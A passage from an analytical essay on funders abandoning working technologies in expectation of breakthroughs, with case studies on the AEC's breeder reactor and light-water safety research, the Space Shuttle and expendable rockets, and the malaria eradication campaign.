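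Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that experts in their data were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This matters for early defunding, because a funder who asks experts about a breakthrough may get a good prediction of whether it will happen but a poor one of when.

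The balance between early and late errors is less reassuring than it looks, because the average delay includes only breakthroughs that eventually happened. It leaves out the many that were predicted but never came. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate the list, and the panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

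Experts have also dismissed breakthroughs that were about to arrive. Rosenberg describes a US National Academy of Sciences committee that in 1940 judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against just over one pound for existing engines. Within a year the British were running a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

Recent forecasts have often underestimated progress in AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for forecasts on AI, climate technology and other subjects. Some were experts in these fields and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the first results. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in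 July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The same people were too hopeful about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast had been $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 600,000.

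Forecasting itself is another example. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match the best human forecasters in ten to fifteen years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two. Cowen's estimate was much closer. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines (AFP, "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future", October 2026). Ben Wilson's "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026) describes a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems.

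A funder therefore cannot correct every forecast by adding a few years to it. For AI, recent experience suggests taking some years off, which reduces the value of any narrow system that a general model will replace. Even so, in the £30m example, the funder can lose at most £30m by going ahead, but can forgo up to £142m by refusing if the breakthrough never comes.

### When the intermediate technology delays the better one

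So far, we have assumed that the intermediate technology doesn't affect when the breakthrough arrives. In practice, it may delay the breakthrough by drawing away researchers and customers, and then funding it can do harm even if it works well.

Many people support natural gas as a bridge between coal and renewable energy. American gas production rose by half between 2007 and 2018 as companies learned to extract gas from shale. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the boom cut emissions from US electricity by about 4.5% in the short run, because gas replaced coal, which emits more carbon. But cheap gas also made it more profitable to improve fossil-fuel power stations. In their model, higher profits draw some inventors away from clean energy, which then improves more slowly and takes longer to replace gas.

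Patent records fit this account. Renewable energy's share of all US patent applications fell from 1.9% in 2009 to 0.8% in 2016. Across 32 countries between 1978 and 2016, when gas prices were 1% lower, domestic patents on clean energy were about 0.25% lower two years later, relative to those on fossil-fuel electricity. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a correlation and mention other possible causes, such as that the easiest clean-energy inventions had already been made. They doubt that cheap Chinese solar panels were the main reason, since American patents on wind power fell too.

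The long-run figures come from the model and are less certain. In the model, the boom leaves emissions from US electricity 30–35% higher in 2100 than they would otherwise have been. If American energy policy had stayed as it was between 2006 and 2020, the country would have fallen into a "fossil-fuel trap", in which the move to clean energy never happens. If the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy subsidies are permanent, the move does happen, but with a substantial delay.

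An intermediate technology that sells well can draw researchers away from a better one. This is almost the reverse of early defunding, and a funder who refuses to pay for an intermediate technology may be trying to prevent it.

Whether it is right to refuse the slower project depends on how much it would delay the breakthrough. Suppose the £30m project keeps a quarter of its benefit after the breakthrough, and the breakthrough will be worth £50m a year once it arrives. If the project draws away enough researchers to lengthen the expected wait from five years to six, the delay costs about £31m, which cancels the project's whole gain. If the two technologies need different people and equipment, there may be no delay.

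Customers and staff can cause lock-in too. Maxwell describes how American hospitals kept using iron lungs after European hospitals had switched to newer ventilators. In Europe, anaesthetists treated most polio patients and already used similar methods in surgery. Their American counterparts were specialists in internal medicine, who did not know the technique and were reluctant to adopt it. The iron lung thus delayed the adoption of a better machine, though there is no sign that it delayed the vaccine.

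Instead of refusing an intermediate technology, a government can adopt it and support the alternatives too. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the shale boom could have made Americans considerably better off if the government had combined it with higher carbon taxes and larger subsidies for clean technology. Rosenberg similarly advises governments to spread research money over several alternatives, because nobody knows which will be needed. He did not object to the large American commitment to nuclear power after the war, even though it ran into trouble, but he complained that the government had concentrated on it so single-mindedly that it neglected other energy sources and ways to use less energy.

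## Did the promised breeder reactor cost water-cooled reactors their safety research?

The American government also concentrated on one technology within its nuclear programme. By 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was spending about half of its energy research money on the breeder, a reactor that would make more fuel than it used. Meanwhile, power companies were ordering reactors cooled by ordinary water, and nobody had tested their emergency cooling in a real reactor accident.

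### Three reactors and a shortage of uranium

In a light-water reactor, the kind in most nuclear power stations, ordinary water flows past rods of uranium. Neutrons split some of the uranium atoms, which release heat and more neutrons. The water carries the heat away and also slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split other atoms. The atoms that split are mainly uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Some of it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also serve as fuel, but the reactor makes too little plutonium to replace the uranium-235 it uses up.

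A breeder reactor produces more neutrons than it needs to sustain its chain reaction, and the spare ones turn a surrounding blanket of uranium-238 into plutonium. It keeps its neutrons fast because a plutonium atom releases more new neutrons when a fast neutron splits it. Water would slow the neutrons down, so the main American design, the liquid-metal fast breeder, used molten sodium as its coolant. Sodium can cool the reactor at low pressure, which makes a broken pipe less dangerous, but it burns in air and reacts violently with water.

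In a molten-salt reactor, the fuel is part of a hot liquid mixture of fluoride salts that flows through the core, gives up its heat and returns. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee wanted to use this design to breed another fuel, uranium-233, from thorium.

Breeders were attractive because people thought uranium was scarce. Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010), in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, trace the worry to April 1944, when Enrico Fermi and other scientists met to discuss nuclear electricity without knowing whether there was enough uranium even for weapons. *The Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program*, a 1975 review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, explains why officials still expected a shortage. The country had about 700,000 tons of uranium worth mining, which light-water reactors would exhaust in 25 to 50 years. Those reactors used only about 2% of the energy in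 their fuel, while a breeder could use 60% or more.

The size of the uranium shortage depended on how many reactors would be built. In 1974 the AEC projected about 2,000 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2008, enough to supply four times the electricity the country actually used that year. Capacity in 2008 was about 100 gigawatts. Uranium also turned out to be much more abundant than expected.

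### Milton Shaw and the breeder

Milton Shaw took charge of the AEC's reactor development in late 1964. He had been an aide to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear programme, and had led the team that built the country's first nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania.

By then, light-water reactors seemed to need less government help. American utilities ordered a hundred nuclear power stations between 1965 and 1970, all of them water-cooled. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *And the Idaho Boost*, Shaw and his colleagues felt that these reactors should no longer need subsidised research. The coal industry had also complained for years about federal support for its competitor. In 1967 the AEC made the liquid-metal breeder its highest priority in civilian reactor development, and in 1971 President Nixon promised a successful demonstration by 1980. Reactor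 manufacturers also expected the breeder to succeed. A 1968 article in Westinghouse's magazine, *Westinghouse Engineer*, warned that delaying it would bring "a large economic penalty".

There were already reasons to doubt the breeder. Rickover had tried a sodium-cooled reactor in a submarine and abandoned it, complaining in 1956 that such reactors were "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair. A private breeder near Detroit partly melted in 1966 and took about four years to repair. In 1971 it produced 3.4% of the electricity it could have produced at full power.

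The AEC cut its light-water research but did not end it. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history that draws on the AEC's own records, reports that the agency spent about $23m a year on this research between 1968 and 1971, down from more than $30m a year in the mid-1960s. *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (Rofer, 2015), however, says that Shaw's division worked only on the breeder from about 1968. Rofer, a chemist, had worked in the reactor division at Los Alamos, which the government closed at about that time.

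Two pressures led to the cut. The Vietnam War was expensive, and in 1967 the Johnson administration told agencies to reduce their spending by 10%. When the AEC requested more money for safety research, the Bureau of the Budget asked why it needed any, since it was licensing commercial reactors as safe. The Bureau refused the large increase the AEC wanted, though it did not insist on a cut. Shaw also had to pay for breeder safety research, which cost $5.2m in the 1969 financial year and $7m in 1970. He took the money from light-water research, although he knew that important questions about light-water reactors were still open. The AEC's commissioners supported him, and the chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was impatient for faster progress on the breeder.

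GAO's figures for the breeder programme as a whole show how small these sums were in comparison.

| Financial year | Spending on the liquid-metal breeder | Share of all federal energy research |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | $133m | 35% |
| 1970 | $144m | 38% |
| 1971 | $168m | 40% |
| 1972 | $234m | 44% |
| 1973 | $280m | 42% |
| 1974 | $354m | 35% |
| 1975 | $481m | 29% |
| 1976 (estimate) | $474m | 26% |

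Light-water research had lost more than $7m a year, or about 5% of the breeder's 1969 funding. Unless Congress had objected to moving the money, the AEC could have made up the loss and kept nearly all of its breeder programme.

### The Loss-of-Fluid Test

If a large pipe breaks in a light-water reactor, the cooling water turns to steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel still produces enough heat to melt it. An emergency system is supposed to get fresh water into the core before the fuel melts. This system became the main protection in 1967, when a task force set up by the AEC acknowledged that a melted core might breach the containment building, the last barrier between the reactor and the public.

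Phillips Petroleum, which ran safety research at the AEC's testing station in Idaho, began a $19.4m programme in 1963 to build a 50-megawatt reactor and deliberately cause an accident in it. According to *The Shaw Effect*, a chapter of Idaho National Laboratory's own history, the operators of this Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, planned to break an 18-inch coolant pipe, withhold the emergency water and study the melting fuel. They expected to do so in the winter of 1968.

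The project soon fell behind, at first for reasons unrelated to the breeder. Commercial manufacturers switched the metal casing of their fuel from stainless steel to a zirconium alloy, so in 1965 Phillips had to change LOFT's design and repeat the safety studies. Then in 1967 the AEC changed the purpose of the experiment. The team had planned to let the core melt, but now it would test whether emergency cooling could prevent that. Both Shaw's division and the AEC's regulators thought the change essential, but Walker reports that designing the new equipment virtually halted construction for two years.

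Shaw also insisted on higher quality. Operators at another Idaho test reactor had ruined a large pipe, which took a year and millions of dollars to replace, and Shaw feared that faulty parts would spoil LOFT's results too. When the project was about 10% complete, he stopped it to "regroup and do the job right". Phillips protested that a reactor built to have an accident did not need the standards of a commercial one. Shaw's standards were so high that suppliers refused to bid for one of the pumps. Construction stopped completely from May 1968 to October 1970.

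Shaw blamed the delays on bad management at Phillips, while the Idaho scientists blamed Shaw. They also disagreed about what was worth studying. Shaw believed that good engineering would prevent a meltdown, so studying how one would unfold was a waste of money. Reactor manufacturers mostly agreed. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force on safety research, objected to experiments on sudden, complete pipe breaks "because things don't break that way". The manufacturers would not pay for more research, and the regulators who wanted the results had no research budget.

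The Idaho history says only that "some people thought" the breeder took LOFT's money as well, although it adds that LOFT did not receive all the funds appropriated for it. Walker found that LOFT's allocation rose gradually, but so did its costs, and he concluded that tight budgets were "perhaps not even the major reason" for the delay. The shortage had a clearer effect on other light-water research. The AEC's contractors had to suspend or end some tests, and the company that ran the Idaho laboratory laid off researchers.

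Semiscale, one of the surviving experiments, showed how valuable this work could be. It was a small model of a reactor's cooling system, with an electric heater in place of nuclear fuel. Between November 1970 and March 1971, the Idaho team used it to imitate coolant accidents and found that steam pressure could keep all the emergency water out of the core. Some officials doubted that the result applied to full-sized reactors, but the AEC adopted stricter licensing requirements for emergency cooling, effective immediately and without the usual comment period. Phillips had planned to finish this stage of testing by July 1969. Because it was late, utilities kept ordering and building reactors for more than a year and a half before anyone discovered the problem.

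Funding for safety research eventually recovered. Dixy Lee Ray, who became chair of the AEC, took safety research away from Shaw, and he left the agency. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Endowment of Uranium* reports that allocations for safety research improved immediately and work on LOFT sped up. This suggests that Shaw's priorities had affected the funding, but federal spending on energy research also rose, from $537m in 1972 to just over $1bn in 1974, which made it easier to fund both safety research and the breeder.

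LOFT's first nuclear test took place on 10 December 1978, seven years later than Phillips had planned. It simulated the complete break of a pipe, with coolant pouring from both ends (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024). Time reported that the test cost $10m, and that critics complained nobody had carried out a real test of a core cooling system in 27 years of atomic power. The emergency system cooled the core, and the fuel stayed cooler than computer models had predicted. The result was reassuring, but regulators had licensed reactors for most of the 1970s without this evidence.

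### The molten-salt reactor

Oak Ridge ran an 8-megawatt molten-salt reactor from June 1965 to December 1969 and showed that the idea was technically feasible. In 1972 the laboratory proposed an eleven-year, $350m programme that would end with a demonstration breeder. That is about $32m a year, at a time when the liquid-metal breeder was receiving $234m.

Cochran and colleagues report that the people whose approval the programme needed were already heavily committed to the liquid-metal breeder. The AEC rejected the proposal, partly because it wanted to develop fewer breeder designs, and in January 1973 it told Oak Ridge to stop work. The government revived the project a year later, turned down a more elaborate plan costing about $720m, and closed the project again in 1976 "for budgetary reasons". In a later interview quoted in Barton's *Milton Shaw*, Alvin Weinberg, who had directed Oak Ridge,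 said that Shaw had "a single-minded commitment to do what he was told to do", and that he had been told to get the liquid-metal breeder built.

The expectation of a liquid-metal breeder clearly helped to end work on Oak Ridge's molten-salt breeder. But Oak Ridge's design was itself an expected breakthrough. A small experiment had shown only that the concept could work, and even the demonstration plant was eleven years away, so utilities could not have used molten-salt reactors while they waited for the liquid-metal breeder. Oak Ridge's design therefore fails the condition that the alternative be live.

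The AEC also objected on technical grounds that a molten-salt reactor would produce surplus fuel more slowly. This matters most when the number of reactors is growing quickly, because each new breeder needs a first load of fuel from the existing ones. Planners at the time expected nuclear capacity to double every decade, which made both uranium look scarce and the molten-salt design look too slow.

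### The end at Clinch River

In 1969 the AEC expected the first commercial breeder to start up in 1984. By 1975 the date had slipped to 1987, but official projections still had 186 breeders running by 2000 and 1,178 by the end of 2019. Utilities and manufacturers told GAO that the early part of this schedule was optimistic and possibly unrealistic. A reactor took eight to ten years to build, so utilities would have to commit money long before they knew whether the first commercial breeder was economical. The estimated cost of the whole programme to 2020 had risen from $3.9bn to $10.7bn. Inflation accounted for about half the increase.

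The government planned to demonstrate the breeder reactor at a plant on the Clinch River in Tennessee. In 1972 the AEC estimated that the plant would cost $699m and start operating in 1979. Two years later the estimate was $1.7bn, with a start in 1982. By 1983 it was more than $4bn, and under the contract the government had to pay nearly all the extra cost.

Breeders also depend on separating plutonium, which can be used in weapons. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium it had separated with American help, Presidents Ford and Carter turned against the practice. Carter tried to cancel Clinch River in 1977, but Congress kept it going, and President Reagan restarted the licensing process in 1981. By then, officials had accepted that breeders would always cost more to build than light-water reactors. Uranium would have had to become many times more expensive for the fuel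 savings to make up the difference. Congress ended the funding in October 1983, after the project had spent about $1.7bn and ordered or received most of its components. In 2000 the United States had no commercial breeders.

### Was this early defunding?

Light-water safety research is a reasonably good example of an expected breakthrough taking money from a slower technology. The AEC cut the research while light-water reactors were in use and a commercial breeder was at least fifteen years away. The research was probably worth its cost, since the Semiscale tests alone led to stricter licensing rules for the whole industry. The shortage of money at the time cannot fully explain the cut, because the breeder's budget grew by about a quarter between 1969 and 1971.

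The evidence about motive is more mixed. In reply to the Bureau of the Budget, the AEC defended its light-water research as the minimum it needed. But it predicted that the cost of this research would fall rapidly within a few years, and that most of its research funds would then go to the breeder, with its promise of "a virtually unlimited supply of low cost energy". Walker gives a clearer account of Shaw's motive, saying that he reduced light-water research so that the breeder could proceed, and that this was easier because he believed the industry should look after its own reactors.

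LOFT is a weaker example of the breeder taking money from safety research than the research programme as a whole. It had a new purpose, new quality standards and a contractor in trouble, so it would probably have been late even with plenty of money. The breeder drew money only from research into how light-water reactors might fail, not from the reactors themselves, which private companies went on building.

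The cut would have been hard to justify even if the breeder had arrived on time. Under the official 1975 schedule, only nine breeders would have been running by the end of 1989, while the country already had 52 commercial light-water reactors and was building more. Operators would have needed to know how to keep those reactors safe for decades after the breakthrough. The AEC's error about the date therefore mattered less than its assumption that the safety research was nearly finished.

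### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Reactors melted down after losing coolant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Rofer argues that engineers might have modified reactors in time to prevent these accidents if Shaw had not shut down research on loss of coolant. But Rofer does not identify the modifications in the article, and Shaw delayed LOFT rather than ending it. LOFT ran its first nuclear test more than three months before the Three Mile Island accident.

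At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and coolant escaped through it. The emergency cooling came on, but the operators misread the situation and turned most of it down. LOFT's first nuclear test involved a far larger and faster leak, so it would have been little help to the operators even if it had happened in 1971. The last stage of the original schedule is more relevant. In 1972 Phillips planned to study emergency systems that delivered water too slowly, and after several years of such experiments, a team might have gone on to study small leaks. Idaho National Laboratory reports that by December 1980 LOFT's managers had designed tests to simulate the Three Mile Island accident.

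The argument is weaker for Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami cut off the electricity that the cooling systems needed. Knowing more about broken pipes would not have restored the power. A design that could withstand a meltdown might have limited the damage, and Shaw's division ignored requests from the AEC's regulators and safety advisers for research on such designs. But Shaw was sceptical of that research for reasons unrelated to the breeder, and after he left the AEC, other people had more than 35 years to do it before the tsunami.

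## Did the Space Shuttle end the rockets it was meant to replace?

Unlike commercial breeder reactors in the United States, the Space Shuttle went into service. It first flew in April 1981, and over the next five years American officials moved satellites onto it and wound down the rockets that had previously launched them.

The rockets the Shuttle was meant to replace were expendable, so each flew only once. The three main families, from smallest to largest, were Delta, Atlas and Titan. The Shuttle was mostly reusable. Its crew flew the orbiter, which had a cargo bay 60 feet long and 15 feet wide, back to a runway, and ships recovered the two solid-fuel boosters from the sea. Each flight discarded only the large external fuel tank.

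### Sixty flights a year

NASA first wanted the Shuttle to serve a space station. After President Nixon put off the station in 1970, the agency had to justify the Shuttle as a cheaper way to launch everything else. *Access to Space* (Duttry, 1993) reports that NASA expected four orbiters to make up to sixty flights a year, at about $10.5m per flight in 1971 dollars. A reusable vehicle is expensive to develop, so it saves money only if it flies often. In 1971 Mathematica, a consulting firm working for NASA, estimated that the Shuttle would save $4bn if it flew 514 missions between 1979 and 1990. By 1973 NASA was forecasting 779 flights and savings of $16bn.

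There was never enough cargo to launch the Shuttle every week. The launch market that America served averaged only 7.5 Shuttle loads a year between 1970 and 1985, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990s* (1986). In 1973, Congress's auditors at the GAO asked who would pay for the satellites to fill weekly launches for thirteen years. They advised Congress not to base its decision on the promised savings.

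NASA knew its flight forecasts were too high. Aldridge's *Assured Access* quotes a 1983 memorandum in which the agency's deputy administrator admitted that in the 1970s NASA had inflated the forecast number of flights "far beyond any realistic limits" to make each one look cheaper.

The official forecasts for 1985 came down slowly. They cover all launches, including those on expendable rockets, measured in Shuttle loads.

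| Date of forecast | Launches expected in 1985 |
|---|---|
| 1979 | 44 |
| 1980 | 39 |
| 1983 | 22 |
| Early 1985 | 14 |
| Actual result | about 12 |

The Shuttle flew nine times that year. NASA had expected to prepare an orbiter for its next flight in seven days, but Aldridge reports that it took closer to sixty days and more than 6,000 people, nearly four times the planned number. The cost never fell to the promised level either. *Total Tally of Shuttle Fleet Costs Exceed Initial Estimates* gives a 2005 calculation by the policy researcher Roger Pielke of about $750m a flight, averaged over the Shuttle's most recent five years of operations. The $10.5m originally promised would have been about $50m in 2005 prices.

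### How Delta and Atlas lost their customers

In 1978, three years before the Shuttle's first flight, President Carter directed that it serve all authorised users of space, including the military and private companies. Officials planned to keep making expendable rockets for two years after the first flight, in case the Shuttle had problems. In 1982 President Reagan made the Shuttle the primary launcher for government satellites and told agencies to switch to it as quickly as practical.

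Satellite designers then began to build for the Shuttle. NASA charged customers by the length of cargo bay they used, so satellites became shorter and wider, and many became too heavy for the existing rockets. Aldridge recalls that congressional staff told him Congress would approve new military satellites only if they were designed exclusively for the Shuttle.

A rocket maker with fewer orders has to spread the cost of its factory, engineers and launch crews over fewer rockets. According to *The Eighties*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, this raised the cost of a Delta launch from $5m in 1970 to $26m in 1980. Lower production did add to the cost, but it was probably not the main cause of the increase. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a Delta cost about 31% less when its maker built eight a year than when it built two. Cutting production from eight to two would therefore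 raise the cost of a launch by about 45%, from $5m to a little over $7m.

Inflation alone would have raised the figure to nearly $11m. The rocket had also grown. The Delta M-6 could send 1,000 pounds towards the high orbit that communications satellites use, while the later 3920 model could send 2,800 pounds. Inflation and the larger rocket could together account for most of the increase. Delta's business also did not shrink steadily. NASA's *Launch Systems*, part of the agency's historical record, shows that Delta launches rose from three in 1980 to eight in 1983, while the Shuttle was still building up its flights, then fell to none in 1985.

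The Shuttle's prices probably did more damage. In 1977 NASA fixed a price of $18m a flight for most users for the first three years of operations, and $12.2m for the Defense Department for six years, both in 1975 dollars. By September 1980 the projected average cost was $27.9m, and the first eight operational flights were expected to cost $116m each. GAO's *NASA Must Reconsider Operations Pricing Policy To Compensate For Cost Growth* (1982) estimated that NASA would subsidise other users by $1.2bn through 1985. NASA deliberately set the price low to get customers to switch to the Shuttle. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a company could launch a typical small communications satellite for $15m on the Shuttle, against $25m on a Delta and $30m on Europe's Ariane.

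NASA's later prices were below the Shuttle's average cost but above the cost of adding a flight. For 1986 to 1988, NASA set a price of $71m in 1982 dollars. Hanushek (1985), testifying to Congress for the Congressional Budget Office, put the full average cost at $150m per flight with 24 flights a year, and $258m with 12. But most of that money would be spent however often the Shuttle flew, and one more flight would add only about $42m. Once the government had built the Shuttle, it could reasonably sell spare room for $71m. A private company selling Delta rockets had to recover all its costs, so it could not match a price that left out most of the Shuttle's.

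The government nevertheless expected private companies to take over the older rockets. Reagan announced this policy in 1983, and a new firm, Transpace Carriers, obtained the right to market Delta but had little success. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, NASA ended the Delta and Atlas production lines in 1985. The manufacturers kept enough of their factories to accept new orders the following year, but they would need time to deliver.

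By then, the older rockets looked as outdated as the forecasts had said they would be. They were expensive compared with the Shuttle's price, they were losing customers, and some new satellites did not fit on them. But much of this happened because officials had believed the forecasts and had set the Shuttle's price and planned the country's satellites on the assumption that it would fly often. Those decisions could take customers away from Delta even though orbiters took longer than seven days to get ready.

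### The Air Force asks for a second way into space

The Air Force accepted the Shuttle-only policy at first. In March 1983 it still planned to close the Titan production line at the end of the year if the Shuttle's sixth flight succeeded. That summer, officials became more worried about the Shuttle's cost, its reduced lifting power and the time needed to prepare it between flights. They began to argue for "assured access", meaning the military should be able to reach orbit even when the Shuttle could not fly.

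Aldridge led this campaign as under secretary of the Air Force, so his account gives one side of the dispute. In January 1984 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told Reagan that relying on the Shuttle alone was a "serious mistake". The Air Force wanted to launch two large expendable rockets a year and keep using the Shuttle for eight to ten missions. It needed a decision soon because the rocket production lines would start shutting down at the end of the year.

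NASA's administrator, James Beggs, thought the Air Force was looking for a way to abandon the Shuttle. NASA argued that the Shuttle could meet the military's needs and was more reliable than expendable rockets because it had not yet failed. It also warned that if the military left, flights would become more expensive for other customers, who would then leave too. Delta already had this problem. NASA was right that costs would rise, since on Hanushek's figures two fewer flights a year would have raised the Shuttle's average cost per flight from $150m to about $160m.

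If the military insisted on another rocket, NASA wanted to build it from Shuttle parts, and it entered two designs in the Air Force's competition. Aldridge says Air Force engineers found that one would be uncontrollable during launch and that the other was designed for payloads much heavier than any that existed. He also says, based on private conversations with contractors, that NASA officials pressed companies not to bid against the agency. A version of Titan won the competition. Meanwhile, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had agreed that the Air Force needed a complement to the Shuttle.

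The two sides settled at a White House meeting in February 1985. The Air Force would buy ten rockets, later named Titan IV, and launch two a year from 1988 to 1992. In return, the Defense Department promised to use a third of the Shuttle's flights for ten years. Aldridge told a Senate subcommittee in April that he could imagine needing more than ten rockets only if a Shuttle crashed or the fleet could not fly for a long time.

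In July 1985 Jesse Moore, who ran NASA's Office of Space Flight, told a House subcommittee that the country needed some kind of capability in case it lost the use of one of its four orbiters. He hoped this would never happen, but said "you can't say that the probability is zero". Hans Mark, a former deputy administrator of NASA, was less worried. At the same hearings he said he saw no technical reason why the Shuttle should not carry everything, and recommended phasing out the Delta, Atlas and Titan rockets by the 1990s.

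### After Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the orbiter Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. NASA did not fly another Shuttle for 32 months.

The government could not quickly go back to the older rockets because manufacturers needed 24 to 36 months to bring new ones into service. The Congressional Budget Office therefore described American launch capacity as "virtually nonexistent" until 1989. According to interagency papers in CIA's *SIG(Space) Meeting, 18 April 1986* (1986), the country had essentially planned to stop using expendable rockets by 1988–89, apart from the Air Force's small programme.

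The remaining rockets had problems too. A Titan had failed in August 1985, another exploded in April 1986, and a Delta failed in May. Having more of these rockets in stock would not have avoided a pause to investigate. But NASA successfully launched another Delta in September, about four months after the failure. Even an unreliable second rocket can be valuable if it is unlikely to be out of service for as long as the first.

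The delayed payloads included the Hubble Space Telescope and probes to Jupiter, Venus and the Sun. Duttry reports that storing, testing and maintaining Hubble cost $7m a month, or $84m a year. NASA now considered the powerful rocket stage that would have sent Galileo, the Jupiter probe, on from the Shuttle's orbit too dangerous to carry with a crew. Without it, Galileo's journey took two years longer, at an estimated extra cost of $100m. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Galileo's main antenna also lost lubricant during storage and repeated trips across the country, and failed on the way to Jupiter.

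Estimates of the backlog varied with assumptions about how much would have flown without the accident. Official forecasts implied about 60 Shuttle loads between 1986 and 1988, but the Congressional Budget Office thought 28 to 32.5 more realistic. The Defense Department's programme to restore its launch capacity cost $11.7bn between 1986 and 1994. That is not the cost of the backlog, because much of the money paid for rockets the military could use, some of which it would have had to buy under any sensible policy.

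Congress raised the Titan IV order from 10 to 23 within months, and the Air Force later increased it to 41. The Air Force also ordered 20 improved Deltas for navigation satellites and 10 improved Atlases for communications satellites. In August 1986 Reagan announced that NASA would stop launching private satellites. NASA was reluctant to accept a smaller role for the Shuttle. At the April meeting it had wanted official policy to keep calling the Shuttle "the primary launch system", while most other agencies preferred "a key element".

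A presidential directive in December 1986 turned the Shuttle from the main launcher for all government payloads into one used almost entirely for NASA's own, according to *Correcting a Policy Mistake* (2019) by Logsdon, a historian of space policy. By then, American rockets had lost many commercial customers to Ariane. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward Leaner Launchers* (1996) reports that the American share of the world launch market fell from 90% in 1982 to 30% in 1992. It attributes the fall to Ariane's lower costs and greater efficiency, so the Shuttle-only policy was probably not the only cause.

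### When the breakthrough arrives but disappoints

The policy built around the Space Shuttle nearly ended the rockets the Shuttle was meant to replace, which makes it a stronger case of early defunding than the breeder reactor. The rockets were still viable, as Delta had made 43 successful launches in a row by November 1984. They were also worth keeping, since the government later paid to bring them back. By the Congressional Budget Office's figures, expendable rockets cost slightly less than a new orbiter even at three Shuttle flights a year, though the orbiter became cheaper at four.

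NASA ended the rocket production lines before the Shuttle had delivered what was expected of it. This is less obvious because the Shuttle had been flying for four years by then, and officials had declared it operational in 1982, after only four test flights. But it was still flying too seldom to carry everything planned for it, and its early customers could afford it partly because NASA was paying some of their costs.

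The evidence of motive is good but complicated. Carter and Reagan said they relied on the Shuttle because of its expected performance, and the Air Force originally agreed. NASA also had itself and its crewed space programme to protect, and it promoted a forecast that its deputy administrator later called unrealistic. When the forecasts fell, the Air Force changed its plans, while NASA kept defending the old plans. Expected performance therefore explains the Air Force's actions well, but by 1984 NASA seems to have been acting mainly to protect the Shuttle.

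The earlier calculations assumed that the older technology loses its value when the breakthrough arrives. With the Shuttle, a funder also had to consider the chance that it would arrive but fail to replace the older rockets. We can account for this with the formula for a technology that keeps part of its value, using the chance of failure as the surviving share. At an arrival rate of 20% a year, a one-in-four chance of failure is enough to turn the three-year, £30m project from a bad investment into a good one.

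The government prepared for the possibility that the Shuttle would fall short by deciding to keep making expendable rockets, but only for two years after the Shuttle's first launch. If officials had instead promised to keep the rockets until the Shuttle reached a certain number of flights a year, they would still have been buying them in January 1986.

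## Which other fields dropped their alternatives, and which kept them?

In malaria control and American car research, funders dropped useful work because they expected something much better. Chipmakers and Boeing heard equally confident forecasts but kept improving the older technology.

### Malaria and DDT

Before the Second World War, malaria workers drained the marshes where mosquitoes bred, used nets and quinine, and tried to adapt their methods to each place. Some also sprayed insecticide on the walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest, but they had to spray again every week. DDT, which the US Army first used against malaria during the war, needed only one or two sprayings a year. In some countries DDT stopped transmission, and the disease did not always return when spraying ended. In 1955 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), approved a campaign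 to eradicate malaria.

Supporters of eradication had reason to hurry because mosquitoes resistant to DDT had appeared in Greece in 1951. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that the campaign's planners thought further research was unnecessary. A regional director of UNICEF called malaria control "a primitive technique" and told the agency's board that eradication would take four or five years, followed by three years of consolidation. Programmes stopped draining marshes and protecting people from bites, and at first they considered even drugs redundant. WHO trained new, preferably young, staff to replace experienced malariologists, who tended to alter the plan to suit local conditions. International money went only to countries that accepted WHO's goal and its methods.

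Malaria research and training suffered while the eradication campaign was still running. In *Unfinished Business*, his presidential address to the American Society of Tropical Medicine and Hygiene, Huff (1963) warned that the decision to back quick eradication "drew off funds" from both. He also blamed the return of many wartime malaria researchers to their own subjects and the belief, encouraged by successes during the war, that the disease would soon disappear. Huff thought funders should have supported the campaign in addition to existing research, not in place of it.

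Jeffery (1976), a later president of the society, explained in *Malaria Control in the Twentieth Century* why funders had not done so. A legislature spending millions to end malaria within ten years would not also pay for basic research on it, and good students would not build a career on a disappearing disease. He believed the field had lost "a generation of malariologists". Supporters of the campaign accused critics like Huff and Jeffery, who both worked on malaria, of protecting their careers, but Huff gave his warning six years before WHO changed course. Large-scale research resumed only in the late 1960s, when the US Army needed new drugs for soldiers in Vietnam.

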